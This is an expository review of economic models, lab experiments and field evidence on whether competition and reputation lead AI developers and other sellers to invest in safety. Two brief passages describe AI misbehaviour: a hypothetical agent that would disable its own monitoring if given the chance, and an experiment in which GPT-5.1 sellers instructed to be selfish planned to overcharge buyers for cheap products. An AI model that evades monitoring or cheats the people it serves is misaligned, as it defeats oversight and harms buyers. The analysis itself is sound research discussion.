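Everyone anticipates the later steps. A firm's cost per unit sold, before the access fee, is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

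Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* scales the extra accident costs from imperfect training. The exponent *β* determines how quickly the extra costs fall as the training data grow. The provider's data are less relevant to a firm's task than the firm's own, so the formula discounts them with *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1.

Let *λ* be the price of one more item of training data, and let *A* be the profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one. An extra item saves the firm *βbA*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^(1+*β*), and the firm keeps adding data until this saving falls to *λ*. It therefore aims for a total level of

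*k*_m = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

The firm adds only the part of this that the provider has not already supplied, so it adds nothing if the provider has supplied all of it.

This target is higher than the one that would maximise the joint profit of the provider and the firms. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from other agencies. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are partly just a transfer. To find the best level for industry profit, Tsoy replaces *A* with a smaller number. If *γ* measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 to 1, then *A* is larger than its replacement by a factor of

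(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*).

With five firms and *γ* = 0.8, this factor is 4.4/1.2, or about 3.7. If *β* is 0.5, the formula for *k*_m raises it to the power 2/3, so each firm aims for about 2.4 times as much safety training as would maximize industry profit.

The table holds *γ* at 0.8, *β* at 0.5 and the size of the market constant, so it does not show that adding competitors makes products safer.

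| Number of firms | Safety level each firm aims for (two firms = 100) | Multiple of the level best for industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 74 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 53 | 3.7 |

With more competitors, each firm sells less and gains less from cheaper production, so it aims for a lower level. The level that maximizes industry profit falls faster.

The provider may spend too little on safety even by the industry's own standard, because its training helps all *m* firms but it receives only part of the benefit through fees. If it charges flat subscriptions, has the same bargaining power as each firm, and *ρ* is 0.5, it chooses only a quarter of the training that would maximize industry profit, as long as the firms still add training of their own. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains alone. Since they make up the difference to *k*_m themselves, the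 immediate loss is mostly duplicated work. Products become less safe only if a better-paid provider would have gone beyond *k*_m.

### What the accident cost leaves out

Tsoy's result depends on accidents costing the firms money through lost reputation or fines. If customers and regulators notice only one accident in a hundred, *b* falls to a hundredth of its former value. With *β* at 0.5, the firms' target then falls by more than 95%, and accidents that training could have prevented become about 4.6 times as common, unless the provider compensates. The same weakness makes the reputation premium so high for rare failures.

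The paper's main measure of welfare is also narrow, because it adds consumers' benefit from the products to industry profit but omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. By this measure, the five firms in the example train about 12% too much. In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for. Applied to the example, the appendix's formula implies that the firms train too little once this harm exceeds about 22% of the accident costs they do pay, assuming enough training could eliminate the harm. Unpaid harm to people other than consumers would also shift the result toward too little training.

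Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lesser errors that become predictably rarer with more data. Tsoy also assumes that safety training does not make the product less useful.

The competition is between firms that use the AI model, and the main analysis has a single developer, so the 2.4 ratio is evidence about travel agencies more than about the AI developers that supply them. Tsoy argues that adding rival developers would lower their fees but leave safety investment unchanged, as long as switching between developers is costly. Without switching costs, developers would compete on price until none made a profit.

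Making the developer liable does not necessarily help either. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and nobody changes how much they invest. Additional liability makes accidents more expensive but also reduces the profits from selling more, and these two effects oppose each other.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

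A developer may also respond to what the law requires of its customers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's system for a field such as medicine. The developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety, the specialist then adds to both, and they share the revenue.

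Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer brings safety to 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. If the developer stopped at 2, the specialist would raise it only to 7, and both would earn less from the less safe product. If a regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 9, the developer can stop at 2 and save money, because the specialist must still reach 9. The final product's safety is then 9, instead of 10 without the rule.

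Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect whenever costs are quadratic, both parties would invest in safety and performance without regulation, and improving either safety or performance does not make improving the other too much more expensive. The effect occurs only if the required level is no higher than the level the market already reaches, and it does not occur if the rule applies to the developer alone. Suitable standards for both parties can increase safety and leave both better off, because each can invest without worrying that the other will do less.

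In Tsoy's model, a rule that sets a minimum below *k*_m for the firms has no effect, because they aim for *k*_m however little the provider does. A regulator would need to know whether real firms fully make up for a careless developer, as Tsoy's do, or only partly.

### When everyone shares the danger

Competition looks much worse in models where one firm's failure harms all of them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is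 more dangerous.

Firms may even race to build something they expect to be harmful. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each firm would lose 400, whoever caused it. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50 to the winner. If two equally matched firms race, each expects 0.5 × 70 − 120 = −85. A firm that drops out expects −120, because its rival will still build AGI with the same risk. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that nobody built it.

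In the paper, this happens above a critical market size. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work, suggests this may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about AI while investing billions in it. These executives may also sincerely want regulation that slows everyone down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further.

A 2025 paper argues that a catastrophe would harm every player equally, whoever caused it, so the risk doesn't affect any player's decision and they all deploy early as if it did not exist. This argument holds only if the risk stays about as high when one player holds back. In the example, a firm would do better to drop out if doing so cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to below about 21%.

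In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources always speed up the development of AGI, but their effect on how dangerous it is depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra computing power may improve safety because each firm can devote more to both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could then make AGI less safe.

### Whether one careful company slows the others

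UChicago Harris also reports a more hopeful result from the paper. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make credible when rivals, like customers, cannot see how much testing a developer does.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about one developer acting alone. The paper considers the period between AI that can automate programming for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three adopt the same limit on the share of computing power they use to make models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%, because safety researchers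 have more time to learn. If only one adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that developers would choose to race that fast. The model therefore illustrates what a common limit could achieve in such a race, but it is not evidence that developers are in one. It also suggests that requiring safety work is a poor substitute for limiting speed. In the model, requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

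Developers that compete repeatedly have another way to restrain each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The threat that both will race later can lead them to go slowly now. Under other conditions on the risk and on how much firms value future profits, permanent racing is the only equilibrium. The threat presumably works better if each firm can tell when the other speeds up.

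### Two rivals or many

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are often the worst case and that further competitors make everyone more careful. This result differs from that of the AGI race paper, which Polborn wrote with two coauthors, so the effect of additional rivals depends heavily on the model.

Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions give a player an advantage in the competition, but a catastrophe follows if any player loosens them past some unknown threshold. The risk therefore depends only on the least careful player's choice, and adding a player who is no more reckless than the rest does not by itself increase it.

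Adding competitors reduces what each player gains from being reckless, because a small advantage matters less against more rivals. With *N* equal players, slightly loosening restrictions improves a player's chance of winning in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. But a player with more rivals also has less to lose from a catastrophe, since it was less likely to win anyway. The first effect is larger if players value winning less than they fear the catastrophe. If they value winning more, adding a third player makes recklessness more tempting.

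In the model, if a slight technical lead almost guarantees victory, any number of players will all drop every restriction, even if the prize is tiny compared with the loss from a catastrophe. How decisive a lead is may therefore matter more than how many companies are competing.

### Whether profit requires alignment

In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Aschenbrenner disputes the race models' assumption that a developer can gain by neglecting safety. Aschenbrenner argues that the use of an AGI could be limited by how well its developer can align it, meaning get it to pursue the goals the developer intends. Society cares about safety and is unlikely to let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. On this view, a method of alignment that clearly worked would be worth a lot of money, and the careful developer would win the race.

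Developers would plausibly supply some alignment even without any action by society, since they profit from the kinds that customers notice. Critics reply that customers pay only to fix the failures they encounter. For example, two AI agents might both follow instructions in all their everyday work, though one would switch off its monitoring if it had the chance and the other would not. Until that chance arises, customers have no reason to pay more for the safer agent.

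Aschenbrenner's main argument relies on society refusing to accept dangerous systems, so it does not depend on customers noticing the danger. It does require experts to recognise the danger, politicians to listen to the right experts, and governments to have some power over what developers release. Aschenbrenner adds that the solution must be clear enough for people to agree that it works. If they cannot tell a working method from a cheaper one that only looks convincing, the developer using the cheaper one can deploy first.

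A company's interest in its own survival is not enough to make it careful either. In the race models, firms know that a catastrophe would ruin them but still race. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who generally favours free markets, argues similarly that buyers who would like every company to be careful may still buy from one that isn't, because a single purchase has almost no effect on the total risk. The essay suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, despite the danger of giving them more power. One reader objected that each company would then have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

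### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what carefulness does for a company and in who suffers when it fails.

| Model | What a careful company gains or loses | Who bears the cost of a failure | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Saves on accidents and wins customers | The firm that sells the product | Each firm aims for less safety, though still more than is best for industry profit |
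| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Falls behind in the race | Everyone | AGI is more dangerous |
| Gan | Falls behind in the race | Every developer | Total risk rises in the cases Gan calculates |
| Polborn | Has a weaker product | Every player | Beyond two, more caution if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe |

Firms in Tsoy's model never have to choose between safety and speed, because the model doesn't include release dates. If better training delayed a travel agency's chatbot by six months, the agency might lose the customers it would have gained from having fewer accidents. Conversely, the race would be less dangerous if safety work also made AI more capable, as some work on following instructions does.

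The race models largely leave out buyers. Gan excludes revenue from customers to isolate the incentive to develop faster. A developer in these models therefore cannot lose sales by releasing a bad product. That assumption is reasonable for a catastrophe that ends the market, but not for a chatbot that gives wrong answers every day. The race models are closer to loss of control over a very capable system than to everyday accuracy, which Tsoy's model fits better.

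Rare failures and misuse resistance fit neither kind well. A rare failure or an act of misuse can do serious harm without ruining the whole industry, and the company responsible may bear only a small share of the harm. Tsoy's *b* could represent that share, but its value is an input to the model. The share depends on how often buyers, courts and journalists trace a failure to the company that could have prevented it.

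## Laboratory experiments on hidden quality and harm to others

The theories so far rest on assumptions about what people do when they could cheat unnoticed or save money at a stranger's expense. Laboratory markets can test these assumptions because researchers decide what buyers can see and who bears the harm, and pay participants according to their choices.

### A seller who knows what the buyer needs

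Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set up such a market with 936 students. Each buyer was equally likely to have a large or a small problem, and only the seller knew which. An expensive version of the product fixed either problem and cost the seller 6 points. A cheap version cost the seller 2 points and fixed only the small problem. Buyers gained 10 points if the product fixed their problem and nothing otherwise, but paid the price either way. Anyone who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points. Four points were worth a euro, and participants earned 14 euros on average in about an hour and a half.

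Sellers posted a price for each version, most often 6 and 8. At those prices, an honest seller earned 8 − 6 = 2 from a buyer with a large problem. A seller who supplied the cheap version but charged for the expensive one earned 8 − 2 = 6, and the buyer lost 8. That buyer found out because the problem remained, but a buyer with a small problem who received the cheap version at the higher price could not detect the overcharge.

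Participants played in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds. The researchers switched four rules on or off, which made 16 versions of the market:

- Under liability, the seller had to fix the buyer's problem.
- Under verifiability, buyers could see which version they had received, so the seller had to charge the price of that version.
- With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but learned nothing about how those sellers had treated others.
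- With competition, buyers saw the prices of all four sellers and chose among them. Otherwise the computer matched each buyer with one seller at random.

The table gives results for six of the versions without verifiability. "Gains achieved" is the share of the possible benefit from trade that buyers and sellers together obtained.

| Rules in force | Buyers who traded | Large problems that got the cheap version | Average price paid | Gains achieved |
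|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 7.1 | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 7.1 | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 5.4 | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 5.8 | 14% |
| Liability | 82% | None, by rule | 7.8 | 84% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | None, by rule | 5.4 | 92% |

Only liability made a large difference to whether buyers got what they needed. Liable sellers still charged for the expensive version in 75% of the cases where they could overcharge, compared with 88% when no rule applied. But the two prices were usually close, so this cost buyers little. Without liability, buyers earned 1.0 point per round on average and would have earned more by staying out of the market.

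Liability was also perfectly enforced in this experiment, because the software did not let sellers leave a large problem unfixed. Nobody had to prove anything in court, and no seller went bankrupt. Dulleck and colleagues note that real liability requires someone to verify the outcome, which may also depend on what the customer did.

### What competition changed

Competition brought prices down by about two points and drew more buyers into the market. It had no clear effect on how often sellers cheated, as the rise from 53% to 73% in the table is not statistically significant. More trade did not produce more benefit, because a cheap version sold to someone with a large problem costs 2 points to supply and achieves nothing.

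Prices help to explain this. With competition and no other rule, the expensive version sold for an average of 5.7 points but cost 6 to supply, so an honest seller charging that price would have lost money on every buyer with a large problem. This is close to what Klein and Leffler's theory implies when buyers chase low prices without asking how the seller can afford them. When liability guaranteed the quality, competition roughly doubled buyers' earnings, from 2.1 to 4.6 points per round.

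Reputation alone did little to improve quality, even though some conditions favoured it. If a seller always supplied the cheap version, buyers caught it about half the time, compared with 1% in the earlier examples of rare failures. Only 32% of buyers who had just caught a seller this way traded in the next round, compared with 57% of those whose problem the seller had fixed. Yet sellers whom buyers could recognise cheated on quality about as often as anonymous ones. They overcharged less, perhaps because buyers could see which price they had paid.

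Earlier work by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found a much larger effect of reputation. In their market, a special case of this one, every buyer needs the high quality, so buyers always discover when they have been cheated. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference in results. If so, the results support the argument that reputation works for experience attributes and weakens as quality becomes harder to check.

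The biggest surprise was that verifiability worked much less well than liability. In theory, it should have worked equally well, because a seller could post prices of 6 and 10, earn 4 on either version and so have no reason to supply the wrong one, and buyers would notice this and trust that seller. But sellers chose such prices only about 4% of the time. Verifiability alone left the gains from trade at 16%. Combined with competition and reputation, it raised them to 46% and cut the share of large problems that got the cheap version from 60% to 36%. This was still far short of what liability achieved. Buyers of AI would be in a similar position if they knew which tests a developer had run but not which ones their own use of the model required.

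When no rule required honesty, 27% of sellers still supplied the right version in all 16 rounds, and a similar share always supplied the cheap one.

### AI agents in the same market

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers in this market, always with competition. In single-round markets with neither liability nor verifiability, buyers traded only if the sellers had instructions to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. With liability, all buyers traded.

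Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all buyers took part. Sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff planned to give almost every buyer the cheap version at the higher price, and sellers with no stated goal planned to do so only slightly less often. The buyers looked mainly at how low the prices were and hardly considered what sellers had an incentive to do at those prices.

The effect of reputation depended on whether the sellers' instructions gave them a selfish goal. With selfish sellers, the four buyers in a market earned a total of 160 over 16 rounds when sellers were anonymous, but only 55 when buyers could recognise them. The buyers would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. With sellers that had no stated goal, recognition raised the buyers' total from 103 to 184. So the buyers did not reliably use what they knew about a seller to punish it.

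Instructions to be fair, or to maximise the combined payoff, nearly eliminated undersupply of quality. But sellers that maximised the combined payoff often charged less than their costs, which no real company could do for long.

The comparison between conditions is sound but limited. GPT-5.1 answered the comprehension questions correctly, and the researchers published their prompts and the model's answers. But they tested only one model, ran 15 markets per condition in the longer version, and asked the model to pretend to be a participant. The agents had no money at stake. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what might happen if companies delegated purchasing to such agents than of how companies behave.

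*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an experiment in which human sellers could let an AI model set prices and treat buyers for them. Many of the sellers who did so told the model to maximise the combined payoff. When human buyers could see each model's instructions, they favoured those sellers, and the market became much more efficient. The improvement disappeared when the instructions were secret. Buyers had good reason to believe what they saw because the researcher ran the models and displayed their actual instructions, whereas an AI developer that publishes a statement of its model's goals offers no such guarantee.

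### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

In the experiments described above, sellers chose how to treat buyers. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, fixed the sellers' behaviour to study how buyers use information about quality. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions about whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could use their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned the participant 30 coins, worth £0.10, whether it came from them or the AI.

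Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the condition. Participants did not know how many were bad, and they got a new set of ten after each decision, so they could not find a good system and stay with it.

In each of these three conditions, half the participants saw only the systems' names, and the other half also saw an accuracy score from a test. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose training data was too poor for their test results to carry over to real use. Each of the six groups had 50 people. A seventh group of 30 people faced nine bad systems but saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which together identified the good system with certainty.

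The design determines how much the accuracy score could help. When six of the ten systems are bad, for example, the four good systems and two of the bad ones have high scores. A participant who picks among the high-scoring systems gets the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 45% for a random pick from all ten. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

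| Bad systems out of ten | Random pick is right | Pick among high scores is right | Measured gain from showing scores, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 coins (not significant) |

A gain of 36 coins amounts to 1.2 more correct answers out of ten. The gain came from better choices among the systems, since people who saw the scores did not use AI significantly more often. With nine bad systems, even a careful reader of the scores would have done better without AI, but participants in both groups still delegated about a third of their decisions. Participants learned little from experience. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

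Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. But participants delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was right 90% of the time. This cost them 147 coins each on average, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

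The amount of business the one good system attracted may matter more for a seller's incentives. Without information, people picked systems more or less at random, so the good system handled roughly 3% of all decisions. With full disclosure, it handled nearly 58%. That increase would give a real developer a strong reason to improve, even if buyers were slower to adopt its product than they should have been.

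The experiment cannot show whether developers would respond in this way, because its sellers were simulated and the price never changed. The disclosed scores were also accurate by design, whereas a real developer can choose which results to publish. The bad systems were implausibly bad, answering only 15% of yes-or-no questions correctly when random guessing would get 50%, so choosing the wrong system hurt buyers more than it normally would. Finally, bad advice in the experiment harmed only the buyers, but a skin cancer test that misleads a clinic also harms the clinic's patients.

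### When a bystander pays

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, studied harm to outsiders directly. Firms in their laboratory market could make either a low-cost product that reduced the earnings of a third party outside the sale or a costlier one that did less harm. In the main version of the market, buyers could tell the two products apart.

In Switzerland, many firms and buyers kept choosing the less harmful product, and it sold for a higher price. If buyers and firms had cared only about their own earnings, the harmful version would have taken the whole market. Some buyers were therefore willing to pay more to protect a stranger.

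More competition among sellers and limits on buyers' information did not generally eliminate this behaviour. But buyers did respond to price, and treated protection of the third party much like any other attractive product feature, which they would buy if it did not cost too much.

Harmful production was significantly more common in China than in Switzerland, although participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others in decisions outside a market. Predicting how buyers will behave in a market from what they say or do elsewhere would therefore be risky. In both countries, buyers in the market showed less concern for others than people who faced a comparable choice individually.

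*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir, 2023) found that making the same decision many times, rather than trading, was responsible for the main result of a well-known experiment that had seemed to show that markets make people callous. In that experiment, run by Falk and Szech in 2013, participants could earn money by letting a mouse die. Bartling and colleagues reproduced the main result, then added conditions that separated trading from repetition. Companies that renew the same AI contract every month might similarly become used to its risks, though neither experiment tested this.

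Buyers' willingness to pay for other people's safety can also change. In a laboratory experiment by Bartling, Valero and Weber, buyers given higher incomes chose the socially responsible product more often. In a 2024 experiment, Bartling, Valero, Weber and Yao found that public discussion can encourage responsible behaviour in a market. According to idw, a German science news service, the researchers cautioned that differences in nationality or income among participants, which they had not considered, might make agreement harder.

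These results make it less likely that competition will always drive out a safeguard that protects strangers. But buyers in the main market knew which product did harm, whereas a company that buys a chatbot usually cannot tell how easily a fraudster could misuse it.

### Causes, stakes and time

In these experiments, researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same. In an ordinary market, firms that face strict liability may also have richer customers, older brands or closer supervision, so it is hard to tell whether liability or something else keeps quality high. Dulleck and colleagues could credit liability for the rise in gains from 18% to 84% because nothing else about the market had changed. But even a simple comparison can change two things at once, as the dispute about the mouse experiment shows.

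It is much less certain whether the size of an effect carries over to AI companies. Students who stand to lose a few euros may be kinder than a company that could save millions by skipping tests. But the students may also be less careful, since they have no brand, employees or later career in the market to protect.

Reputation is probably more effective than the 2011 experiment suggests, because everyone in it knew that the market would close after 16 rounds, whereas an AI developer may expect to sell for decades. Buyers also learned only from their own purchases, and Dulleck and colleagues leave open whether a public record of every seller's conduct would have worked better.

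Laboratory experiments are least informative about rare failures. The 2011 experiment was large, but its 468 buyers made only 7,488 decisions about whether to trade. If every decision had led to a purchase, and the product had a serious fault that appeared once in 100,000 uses, the chance that any buyer saw the fault would have been about 7%.

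## Field evidence from restaurants, airlines, cars, software and web certificates

Unlike laboratory markets, real markets have established brands, long time horizons and rare failures, but they make it harder to isolate causes. The five markets in the table differ in who suffers from poor quality and in how people outside the company discovered it.

| Market | What buyers cannot see | Who suffers | How outsiders found out |
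|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Kitchen hygiene | The diner | Grades from county inspectors |
| Airlines | Maintenance and training | Mainly passengers | Crashes and official investigations |
| Diesel cars | Exhaust emissions on the road | Anyone who breathes the air | University researchers with portable equipment |
| Software | Security flaws | The buyer, and people attacked through the buyer's computer | Attacks, and researchers who publish flaws |
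| Websites | Spyware, junk mail and misuse of data | The visitor | Automated tests |

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County inspectors had scored restaurant kitchens for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county board voted to make restaurants display their inspection results. From 16 January 1998, inspectors issued a card after every visit, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s and the numerical score for anything lower.

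Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, collected records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 and used sales-tax records to match 13,544 restaurants to their quarterly revenue. They compared each restaurant with itself before and after the cards were introduced, allowing for two changes in the scoring rules. Requiring restaurants to display the cards raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, or about 5%.

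The revenue figures suggest why. Before the cards, improving hygiene did not raise a restaurant's revenue. Once display was compulsory, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before the cards, those with a B 0.7% more and those with a C 1% less. For a restaurant with average revenue of about $260,000 a year, an A was worth nearly $15,000. Diners had evidently already cared about hygiene but lacked a way to judge it.

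Some of the 88 cities in the county took months to make display compulsory. Until then, restaurants there received the same cards but did not have to display them. Revenue in those cities did not differ significantly between restaurants with an A, a B or a C, so diners apparently did not treat a missing card as a bad sign, contrary to Grossman's unravelling argument. Jin and Leslie suggest that press coverage had stressed compulsory display, so diners who saw no card assumed that the inspector had not come yet. AI developers that withhold bad results can likewise be mistaken for developers that ran no tests.

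Scores in those cities still rose by 3.25 points. That might support the unravelling argument, but owners may also have been preparing for display to become compulsory.

Some of the improvement was probably not real. Before 1998 the scores formed a smooth curve, but afterwards they spiked at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking occasional violations to give a restaurant an A instead of a B. An AI safety grade with a sharp cut-off would put similar pressure on evaluators, particularly those who rely on the developer for access to its models.

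Grading has also worked unevenly elsewhere. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, was much more critical. It found that New York's inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable, and that grading distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

How customers receive the information matters too. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on a project with San Francisco and Yelp that added the city's hygiene scores to restaurants' pages on the review site. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst scorers reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second one. Most buyers of AI will never open a 200-page system card, so a short warning when they buy might well influence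 them more.

### Whether fewer people fell ill

Better scores and higher revenue do not prove that the food became safer, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that people nearly always catch from food. In 1998 these admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using their full statistical model, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory display reduced these admissions by 20%.

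This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates on adopting restaurant grades and found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of them. But they re-examined the result and concluded that the evidence does not support it.

The original data began in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer record shows a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994, apparently because of contamination at one large egg ranch. Cases were already falling across the region when Los Angeles issued its first card. Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in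 Los Angeles.

They then ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, which none had. With the new data, the model estimated that the compulsory cards cut admissions by about 27% in Los Angeles and that the imaginary cards cut them by about 24% elsewhere.

The model also assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for foodborne illness followed the same trend as admissions for other digestive disorders, but foodborne admissions were falling while the others rose. When Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of compulsory display was zero.

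Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledge that the fall is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find it implausible that the benefit spread from Los Angeles across Southern California, an area of more than 55,000 square miles. If it had, the drop in illness should have come first and been largest in Los Angeles, but the original model shows the same drop everywhere in the first quarter of 1998. The egg explanation fits this pattern much better.

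The estimate of zero is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise, so the cards may still have affected health. Ho and colleagues neither examined nor disputed the findings on scores and revenue.

The dispute also shows that rare failures are hard to measure, even with official records for millions of people. Los Angeles County had only 309 to 431 of these admissions a year. Ho and colleagues came to the question while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County, and found that hospital admissions there fluctuated too much to reliably reveal even a 20% effect. A safety label for AI would have the same problem. Its sponsors could soon tell whether customers preferred products with good grades, but they might need many years to learn whether those products caused fewer serious accidents.

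### Clean kitchens before the grades

A quarter of Los Angeles restaurants already had A-level hygiene before the county introduced grade cards, even though inspectors had little power to enforce it. The county did not fine restaurants for violations and closed them only in extreme cases, such as an infestation or two consecutive scores below 60.

*Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) used 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants to test whether reputation explained why some restaurants were clean. Before grade cards were introduced, chain restaurants scored higher than independent ones, and the gap roughly halved afterwards. This makes sense if customers who have a bad meal at one branch avoid the others too, because a chain then has more to lose from a dirty kitchen than an independent restaurant.

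Before the cards, franchised branches, whose owners pay to use the chain's name, scored about a point lower on average than branches that the chains owned themselves. A franchise owner who saves money on cleaning keeps all of the saving, but the whole chain shares the damage to its name. At Burger King the gap fell from 4.9 points before the cards to 0.1 after, presumably because customers could now see each branch's own grade.

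Reputation also worked better in areas where restaurants had more repeat business. But Jin and Leslie wrote in the magazine Choices that restaurants' incentives to maintain good hygiene were probably weak before 1998, because customers could not see much of a restaurant's hygiene and inspectors had little power to punish violations. They suggested this may be why only a quarter of restaurants reached A level.

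A company that builds its product on a famous AI model is in a similar position to the franchisee. Customers may trust the product because of the model's name, and may blame the model for a fault that the company introduced. *The Economics of Collective Brands*, a theoretical paper, argues that a shared name covers more sales, so customers learn faster whether it deserves their trust, which makes quality more valuable to every business that shares the name. But it also argues that these businesses can free-ride on one another unless somebody monitors them.

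### Airline crashes and share prices

Passengers cannot inspect an airline's maintenance, but they do hear about crashes. If the risk to their reputation can make sellers in any market guard against rare failures, it should do so in the airline industry.

*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) used share prices to test whether investors expect passengers to avoid an airline after a crash. If they do, the airline's shares should fall by more than general market movements would explain. *The Flight from Equity*, a 1987 article in *Regulation*, then a magazine of the American Enterprise Institute, summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered 56 fatal crashes of American airlines between 1964 and 1979. After the 31 crashes that the federal aviation regulator blamed on pilot error, the airline lost an average of 2.4% of its market value, or $7.3 million. After the other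 25, where the regulator did not find the airline at fault, its shares did not react.

Mitchell and Maloney attributed 34% of the loss to higher insurance premiums. That leaves about $4.8 million per crash for lost business and goodwill. Andrew Chalk found a similar pattern among aircraft makers, in a study that the same article summarises. The makers lost 3.8% of their value, or about $21 million, when a crash was their fault.

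Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found less hopeful evidence. They compared passenger numbers after an accident with the numbers otherwise expected. They found little or no effect on demand before 1978, when the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, and only weak signs of one for later crashes. Airlines' stock market value did fall significantly, by an average of $4.5 million, but this was small relative to what an accident costs society.

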